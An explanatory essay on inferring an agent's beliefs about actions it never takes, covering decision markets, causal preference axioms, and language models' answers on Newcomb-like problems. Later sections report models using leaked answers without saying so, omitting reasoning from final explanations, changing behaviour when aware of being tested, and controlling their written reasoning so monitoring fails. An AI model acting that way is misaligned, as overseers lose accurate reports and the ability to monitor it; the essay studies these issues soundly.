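Companies that ask experts for advice also need to know what the experts believe about actions nobody will take. In a *decision market*, experts forecast the result of each option, and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one. Robin Hanson, who proposed the idea in 1999, suggested scoring only the forecasts for the chosen option and voiding the rest.

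*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert can profit from lying under this arrangement. A company will invest in solar or wind, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current market estimates of those chances are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to make a forecast agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

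The company pays experts for improving on the previous forecast, using a standard formula called the quadratic scoring rule. An expert who believes the probability is q expects a forecast of p to score 2(p − q)² less than a forecast of q. Correcting solar from 2/3 to 1/3 therefore earns an expected 2 × (1/3)², or about 0.22, if the company invests in solar. But if the expert is honest, the company chooses wind because it looks better, and the expert earns zero for leaving the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance at all, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn 0.22. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

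Chen and colleagues' solution is to give every option some chance of being taken, such as 90% for the better-looking option and 10% for the other, and to divide each score by the probability of the option the company took.

- An honest expert makes wind look better, so the company takes solar 10% of the time. The expected payment for solar is 0.1 × (0.22/0.1) = 0.22, and the payment for wind is zero.
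- A lying expert makes solar look better, so the company takes it 90% of the time. The expected payment for solar is 0.9 × (0.22/0.9), which is again 0.22. But the false forecast for wind is off by 0.4, which costs 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 on average.

| Expert's forecast | Company always takes the better-looking option | Company takes it 90% of the time and scales the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.22 |
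| Wind has no chance | 0.22 | −0.10 |

The scaling is the same inverse weighting that importance sampling uses, and it has the same problem, which is that rare actions get very large weights. In the honest case, the expert gains or loses 2/3 on the solar forecast before scaling. That becomes 6.67 if the company chooses solar 10% of the time, and 667 if it chooses solar once in a thousand decisions. The expert must be able to pay such losses and care only about the average result.

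A market needs this randomness to give every expert a strict reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues' proof compares two experts who disagree only about an option the company is certain not to take. Any given forecast earns both experts the same expected score, so the same forecast is best for both, but it can't match both their beliefs. With a single expert there are exceptions, but they cover only a negligible set of forecasts.

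The company can instead pay a single expert only for recommending an option. It can then follow the advice every time, but it learns only which option the expert thinks is best, and an agent's own choice already reveals that. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other ways around the problem, including paying for forecasts of a related outcome that the company can observe whatever it decides, and having several experts compete in a zero-sum contest.

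### Causal beliefs from preferences

An experimenter can also ask the agent to choose between interventions rather than make forecasts. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove that a complete enough set of such preferences reveals the agent's causal model, meaning its formulas for how each variable depends on the others.

Their main tool is a test of indifference. Recall the tribe that performs a ritual every morning because its members think the sun would not rise otherwise. An experimenter could ask them to compare two options:

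- Skip the ritual.
- Skip the ritual and make the sun rise anyway.

If the members believe the sun would rise without the ritual, they are indifferent to making it rise, because doing so adds nothing. If they prefer making it rise, they must believe the sun would not rise if they skipped the ritual. The comparison therefore reveals a belief about skipping the ritual, which the tribe has never done.

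Halpern and Piermont show that an agent's preferences fit a single causal model, together with probabilities for outside factors and values for outcomes, if and only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else, and another rules out circular causation. The agent may be unsure about the outside factors but not about how variables affect one another. If the preferences violate any of the axioms, the observer learns that no model of this type fits, but not what rule the agent follows instead.

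The model is unique only if the agent cares about every variable. If the tribe didn't care whether the sun rose, it would be indifferent between the two options whatever it believed.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows how the agent ranks every possible plan, including plans such as "if it is cloudy, skip the ritual; otherwise perform it." With two variables that the agent can set and one outside factor, each taking two values, there are 8 possible states of the world and 9 interventions. A plan assigns an intervention to each state, so even this small world has 9⁸, or about 43 million, plans to rank.

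Halpern and Piermont don't say how many comparisons an observer would need just to recover the causal model, but their definitions imply the following numbers for each setting of the outside factors:

| Variables with two values | Possible interventions | Indifference tests in total | Tests needed if the axioms hold and the model is unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 | 12 |
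| 10 | 59,049 | 393,660 | 5,120 |

The last column is smaller because the observer can fix all the variables except one, test what the agent expects of that one, and repeat this for every combination.

The agent also needs a reason to answer these questions carefully. The experimenter could promise to pick one comparison at random and carry out whichever option the agent preferred. With 5,120 comparisons, each would have a 1 in 5,120 chance of being picked, so the agent would face a small chance of having an action it never takes carried out. Decision markets use the same solution, but it works only for interventions that the experimenter can perform, and nobody can offer the tribe a sunrise. Halpern and colleagues cite the 2024 theorem as showing that behavior can reveal an agent's current beliefs, but in this example the behavior would have to include choices that no experimenter could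 honor.

### Forcing the action or changing its payoff

An experimenter who wants to know what an agent expects from B could occasionally force it to take B. Suppose they announce that they will override the agent's choice with B in a random 1% of rounds, ask for a forecast beforehand, and scale the payment as Chen and colleagues suggest. The agent then has a good reason to report honestly what it expects from being forced to take B. For a slot machine, this is also what the agent expects from choosing B, since the payout doesn't depend on who chose the arm.

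In Ann and Bob's game the two can differ. Siniscalchi points out that if Bob sees Ann go out, he might infer that she will pick Bach, because she has given up a sure 2 and can do better only by picking Bach and getting 3. He would then pick Bach too. If Ann expects him to reason this way, she expects him to pick Bach.

If the experimenter removes the option of staying home, Bob can no longer infer anything from Ann's going out, and she may expect him to pick Stravinsky. She would then honestly report a belief that she doesn't hold about the original game. Siniscalchi warns that the same can happen if the experimenter only sometimes sends Ann out when she chooses to stay home.

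Changing a payoff can have the same effect. Lowering the payoff of the action an agent takes separated the two proof-searching agents in the five-and-ten problem. If the experimenter lowers Ann's payoff for staying home from 2 to 0.5, however, going out can be worthwhile even if she plans to pick Stravinsky, which could pay her 1. Bob can then no longer infer from her going out that she will pick Bach. Ann's expectation about Bob may therefore change with the payoff, and an observer who assumes it stayed the same will misread her next choice.

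A bonus for taking B can be misleading even when no other player is involved. Suppose an agent expects 5 from A and 3 from B, and the experimenter raises a bonus on B until the agent switches. If the bonus doesn't affect its beliefs, the agent switches when the bonus reaches 2, and the observer correctly infers that it expected 3 from B. But the agent may wonder why anyone would pay it to take B, and lower its estimate of B to 2. It then switches when the bonus reaches 3, and the observer infers an estimate of 2, which the agent holds only because it was offered the bonus.

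The experimenter could lie instead of changing the game, for example by telling Bob that Ann has gone out when she hasn't. Brandts and Charness note that experimental economists forbid this. Lying also stops working once people suspect it.

Forcing an action is most misleading when a predictor is involved. Suppose an agent always takes one box in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. The experimenter makes it take two boxes in a few random rounds and pays it for accurately forecasting the payoff in those rounds. As in the earlier test, the correct forecast is 15 if the predictor doesn't foresee the overrides and 5 if it does. If the predictor doesn't foresee them, an evidential reasoner will forecast 15, even though it takes one box because it expects only 5 from choosing two.

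A causal agent that understands the setup gives the same answers as the evidential reasoner in both cases. The forecasts show what each agent thinks the predictor knows about the experiment, but not which decision theory the agent uses.

The experimenter can instead leave the agent's choice alone and offer a bet on whether the opaque box is full. Anyone can settle this bet by opening the box at the end of the round, just as Bob's report settled Ann's. Suppose an evidential reasoner takes the bet, and so does a causal agent that takes one box only because a contract fines it for taking two. Both are almost certain that the box is full. This is enough to work out what the causal agent expects from taking two boxes, which is 15 minus the fine. The evidential reasoner's estimate depends on how likely it thinks the box is to be full if it takes two, and a bet on that is void whenever the reasoner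 takes one.

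## Do a system's own statements or its internal workings settle the question?

If the agent is a language model, an experimenter who can't settle a bet about an untaken action can ask the model about it. The model often answers correctly because its training text describes other people taking that action.

A language model's errors can have a different source from a simple learner's. The greedy learner with two slot machines keeps its low estimate of B only because it avoids B. A language model's estimate of B may come from a textbook or a forum post, in which case it would be the same whatever the model did. If the text was reliable, an observer may learn B's true value from the model's answer, which they could never learn by watching the model take A. But the answer may not match the estimate the model uses when it chooses, and it may not show how the model reached that estimate.

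### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about problems where an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do. The dataset is now called DTBench, and Epoch AI counts 537 questions in it, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test ability, for example by asking what causal decision theory would recommend in some situation. These questions have correct answers that a second expert checked, and random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 have no correct answers and test attitude, for example by asking the model what it would do where decision theories disagree.

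The main result in 2024 was that models which did better on the ability questions also agreed more often with evidential decision theory on the attitude questions. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post that tested newer models informally, notes that the tendency to take one box also rose with scores on general tests of ability.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the ability questions correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, repeats the 2024 analysis on the company's recent models and finds the same correlation. It also finds that giving a model more time to reason raises both its ability score and its agreement with evidential decision theory. The attitude recorded for a model therefore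 depends partly on how long it reasons before answering.

A score of 98% shows that a model can work out what each theory recommends, but not which theory, if any, it uses to make its own choices.

### Which theory do the answers fit?

A model can agree with evidential decision theory on most questions while following a different theory. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as an evidential agent does. DTBench scores answers only against causal and evidential decision theory, so most of a functional agent's answers would be scored as evidential.

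The two theories disagree about XOR blackmail. In this problem, a perfect predictor writes to the agent to demand $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: a scandal is coming that will cost the agent $150 million, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. After the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Suppose scandals happen 1% of the time. An agent that always refuses loses an average of $1.5 million. An agent that always pays gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, and loses an average of $100.5 million.

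Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory, or a close relative of it, would recommend:

- In 90 of them, the model concluded that the functional and evidential theories agreed, and it always gave the answer they favored.
- In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory sided with causal decision theory against the evidential one, and it gave the functional answer 10 times.

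Anthropic suggests that the model may be leaning toward functional decision theory. The only evidence for this is the 12 transcripts, and no expert had labeled what functional decision theory recommends on these questions. In the transcript about XOR blackmail, the model named the paper the problem came from, recalled that the paper favors refusing to pay, and wrote that this was the expected answer. It may have refused because it follows the theory, or because it recognized a test question and knew the expected answer.

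The evidence about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, points the other way. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that model's system card, the dataset's developers sorted 17 questions on which the model didn't fully agree with evidential decision theory. Functional decision theory gives the same advice as the evidential theory on 13 of them, so it can't explain the disagreement there. The two theories clearly differ on only 2.

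For this count, the developers left out some questions that also measure other things. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves more causally than evidentially. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as the causal answer, but a model could give it just because it thinks assistants have no such duty.

Asking a model to name its decision theory produces much more uniform results. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 denied endorsing evidential decision theory, although its answers mostly agreed with that theory. The name a model gives may reflect its training data about the theories more than how it would choose.

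### When the choice doesn't follow from the stated payoffs

The seven models in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, all current in early 2026, took one box in the standard version of Newcomb's problem. The post's author then asked whether they would change their answer if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent would expect:

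- one box: 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991
- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010

DeepSeek V3.2 did this calculation and switched to two boxes. Grok 4 got the same two figures and stayed with one.

None of the three theories supports Grok's choice of one box at 99% accuracy, although the post calls it the more principled answer. A causal agent takes both boxes at any accuracy. An evidential agent takes both because $1,010 is more than $991, and a functional agent would normally compare the same two numbers. One box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. So either the payoffs Grok stated didn't determine its choice, or it relied on an unstated assumption about the predictor. An observer who accepted the two figures as Grok's beliefs, and assumed that it takes the action with the higher one, would have wrongly predicted that it would take both boxes.

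Claude Opus 4.5 also stayed with one box, and added that, on introspection, the size of the million-dollar prize had been part of the appeal. The post leaves open whether this was self-knowledge or an imitation of it. An observer could test the claim as a prediction about the model's behavior by posing the problem in many fresh conversations with different prizes. If the rate of one-boxing didn't fall as the prize shrank, the model's account would be wrong. If it did fall, the model would have predicted its own behavior correctly, but it might have relied on knowing that people respond to large sums. Even from perfect self-prediction, the observer would learn only the model's policy, which they could also learn by watching what it does.

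A transcript in the Kimi post shows that a model's final explanation can omit considerations that appeared in its working. Kimi K2.6 plays one of two stallholders who must each hold their price or cut it. The other is a copy of the same model with the same instructions. Kimi first argued for cutting, switched several times and settled on holding. It wrote in its working that many puzzles like this are designed to elicit cooperation, but its final answer gave only the argument that identical copies will choose alike.

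The model's full working shows a possible reason for the choice that the final answer leaves out, but a reader still couldn't tell which of the two reasons mattered. To help find out, a researcher could delete the remark about puzzles, let the model continue from there many times, and see whether it holds its price less often than when the remark is left in.

Kimi's claim about its copy is also a prediction of its own behavior, which an observer can check. Kimi wrote that the two outputs would be perfectly correlated. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. If Kimi held its price in 70% of attempts, two independent copies would match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

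### Training the choices changes the stated theory

The stallholders' game is a prisoner's dilemma between copies. The Kimi post uses it to test whether training a model's choices also changes the decision theory it endorses. These are the model's payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Model defects | 2 | 0 |

Whatever the copy does, defecting pays 1 more. But if each copy cooperates with probability p, the average payoff is

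p × (2p − 1) + (1 − p) × 2p = p

so the best policy is always to cooperate. Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with two-boxing in place of defection.

In training, the model makes 16 attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's reward is its average payoff against the other 15. If 8 attempts cooperate, each cooperator averages about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Training makes attempts that beat the group's average more likely, along with the reasoning they contain, so both defection and causal arguments for it become more likely. This continues even though the average payoff falls as cooperation becomes rarer.

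After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers, about a third of those that had agreed only with evidential decision theory, moved to the causal side, and only 2 moved the other way.

A model's statements and choices are connected, at least when training rewards both together. But they can disagree in places, and the trained model's statements also disagreed with each other. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, it said yes 18 times out of 20, compared with 0 out of 20 before training. When asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favor such cooperation, recommends irrational behavior in this game, it said yes 0 times out of 20 both before and after training. When the question mentioned the forum, the model tended to reason its way back to the view that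 cooperating is rational. An observer who asked only one of the two questions would get a clear but misleading picture of what the model believes.

Cooper and colleagues' 2026 index includes a more systematic check for contradictions. It asks separate copies of a model for related probabilities, such as the probability of A and the probability of A and B together, which can't be higher than the first. The scores use 567 tests that the researchers approved by hand, and even the best models are far from fully consistent. When a model fails, its answers don't all come from a single set of probabilities. Even a model that passes, and so has coherent stated beliefs, may not use them when it acts.

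### Does a model report how it reached an answer?

An observer can learn a model's decision rule by asking only if the model reports honestly and accurately how it reached its choice. Anthropic tested this in a setting where the experimenters could check the model's account. They gave models problems to solve on internal company systems, made leaked answers easy to come across, and looked at whether models that had seen a leak said so.

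Even when instructed to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of these cases. When the instructions described using leaked information as cheating, every Claude model became less likely to mention using it in its final explanation. The models admitted using it in the vast majority of cases when asked directly in a follow-up message, so they could have said so in their first account but left it out.

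Asking a model whether it opened a leaked file is an easier test than asking it to explain a preference for one box. The model can reread its transcript to check whether it opened the file, but the transcript doesn't contain the internal computation that produced its next word.

Recent models have raised such doubts about their own statements. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5 about its circumstances, the model repeatedly asked the company to check its answers against evidence from its internal states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Mythos 5.1, reports that the model often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. The same doubt applies to statements about decision theory, since training Kimi's choices changed the theory it endorsed. Mythos 5.1 is also among the models best able to control what their written reasoning contains, so reading that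 reasoning does not reliably resolve the doubt.

### Reading code and tables

An observer who can look inside an agent doesn't need to rely on what it says. In the five-and-ten problem, the proof-searching agent's source code is its decision rule. The code shows the order in which the agent looks for proofs and whether the agent has a chicken rule. The observer can run the search to find out what the agent concludes, and therefore believes, about the ten, and can get the ten's true payoff from the universe program.

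A language model's code is much less informative. It specifies how to multiply and combine billions of numbers learned in training, and whatever rule the model uses to choose between boxes is contained in those numbers.

A learner that stores its estimates in a table falls between these extremes. The non-exploring learner, for example, takes one box every time and expects 10 from one box and 9 from two. An observer can read the 9 from its table without changing any payoffs.

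The table doesn't give the true value or show where the 9 came from. It could be an initial guess. It could also be the average of five earlier trials, two that paid 15 because the predictor failed to foresee them and three that paid 5 because it did foresee them:

(2 × 15 + 3 × 5) / 5 = 9

If the learner also stored how many times it had tried each action, the observer could tell these histories apart.

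The observer would have to read the learner's code to find its rule. The rule might be to move each estimate toward the latest payoff and take the action with the highest estimate. That rule doesn't refer to causes or evidence, and it can lead the learner to take either one box or two.

The observer also can't apply findings about this design to another design with the same table. A simple learner, an evidential reasoner and an infra-Bayesian agent could all store 10 for one box and 5 for two, but the simple learner would react differently from the other two to the coin-toss announcement because the code that fills its table is different.

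### Reading neural networks

Some neural networks estimate a value for each available action, and an observer can read these estimates like entries in a table. The estimate for an action that never appeared in training can be arbitrary, but the network still uses it to choose between actions.

Other networks, including language models, produce only probabilities for what to do next. Suppose a network takes action A 99.9% of the time and action B 0.1% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio is about 6.9, but this doesn't mean the network estimates B's reward to be 6.9 lower than A's. Training may have made B less likely without the network ever forming an estimate of its reward. If a language model does have such an estimate, the observer has to look for it in the activity between input and output.

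One tool for this is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers developed to read the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many Jacobians to produce a fixed translation for each layer of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar internal activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, this version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

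A lens like this might show that the concept of a prediction is active while a model considers the two boxes. That would be evidence that the model takes the predictor into account, but not evidence of how it does so. The concept could be active both in an evidential reasoner that treats its choice as a sign of the prediction and in a causal reasoner that notes the prediction is already fixed.

It is also hard to show that a concept affects the choice. Anthropic has an investigator with tools of this kind examine transcripts of its models, and a judge then scores how strongly an internal state is tied to something the model did. By this measure, awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company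 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior. A judge who sees both the internal state and the choice may find a plausible link between them even if the model would have made the same choice without that state.

Changing the internal state is a stronger test. In Mythos 5, Anthropic weakened the activity associated with awareness of being graded, and this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

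An observer could try something similar with Newcomb's problem by looking for internal activity that tracks how reliable the predictor is, then altering it to match a predictor that tosses a coin. A model that takes one box because it links its choice to the prediction should switch to two, while a model that takes one box because it remembers this as the recommended answer should still take one. The test resembles telling the model that the predictor tosses a coin, but doesn't depend on the model believing it. It still wouldn't separate evidential from functional decision theory, since both recommend two boxes when the prediction is random.

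Such tests matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, and toward tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense. They are best suited to detecting particular thoughts, such as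 a suspicion of being tested, and so may reveal some of a model's beliefs. To identify a model's decision theory, an observer would have to trace how the model combines the payoffs, the prediction and its own expected choice. Lindsey's team has found such detailed accounts of a model's mechanisms difficult to produce.
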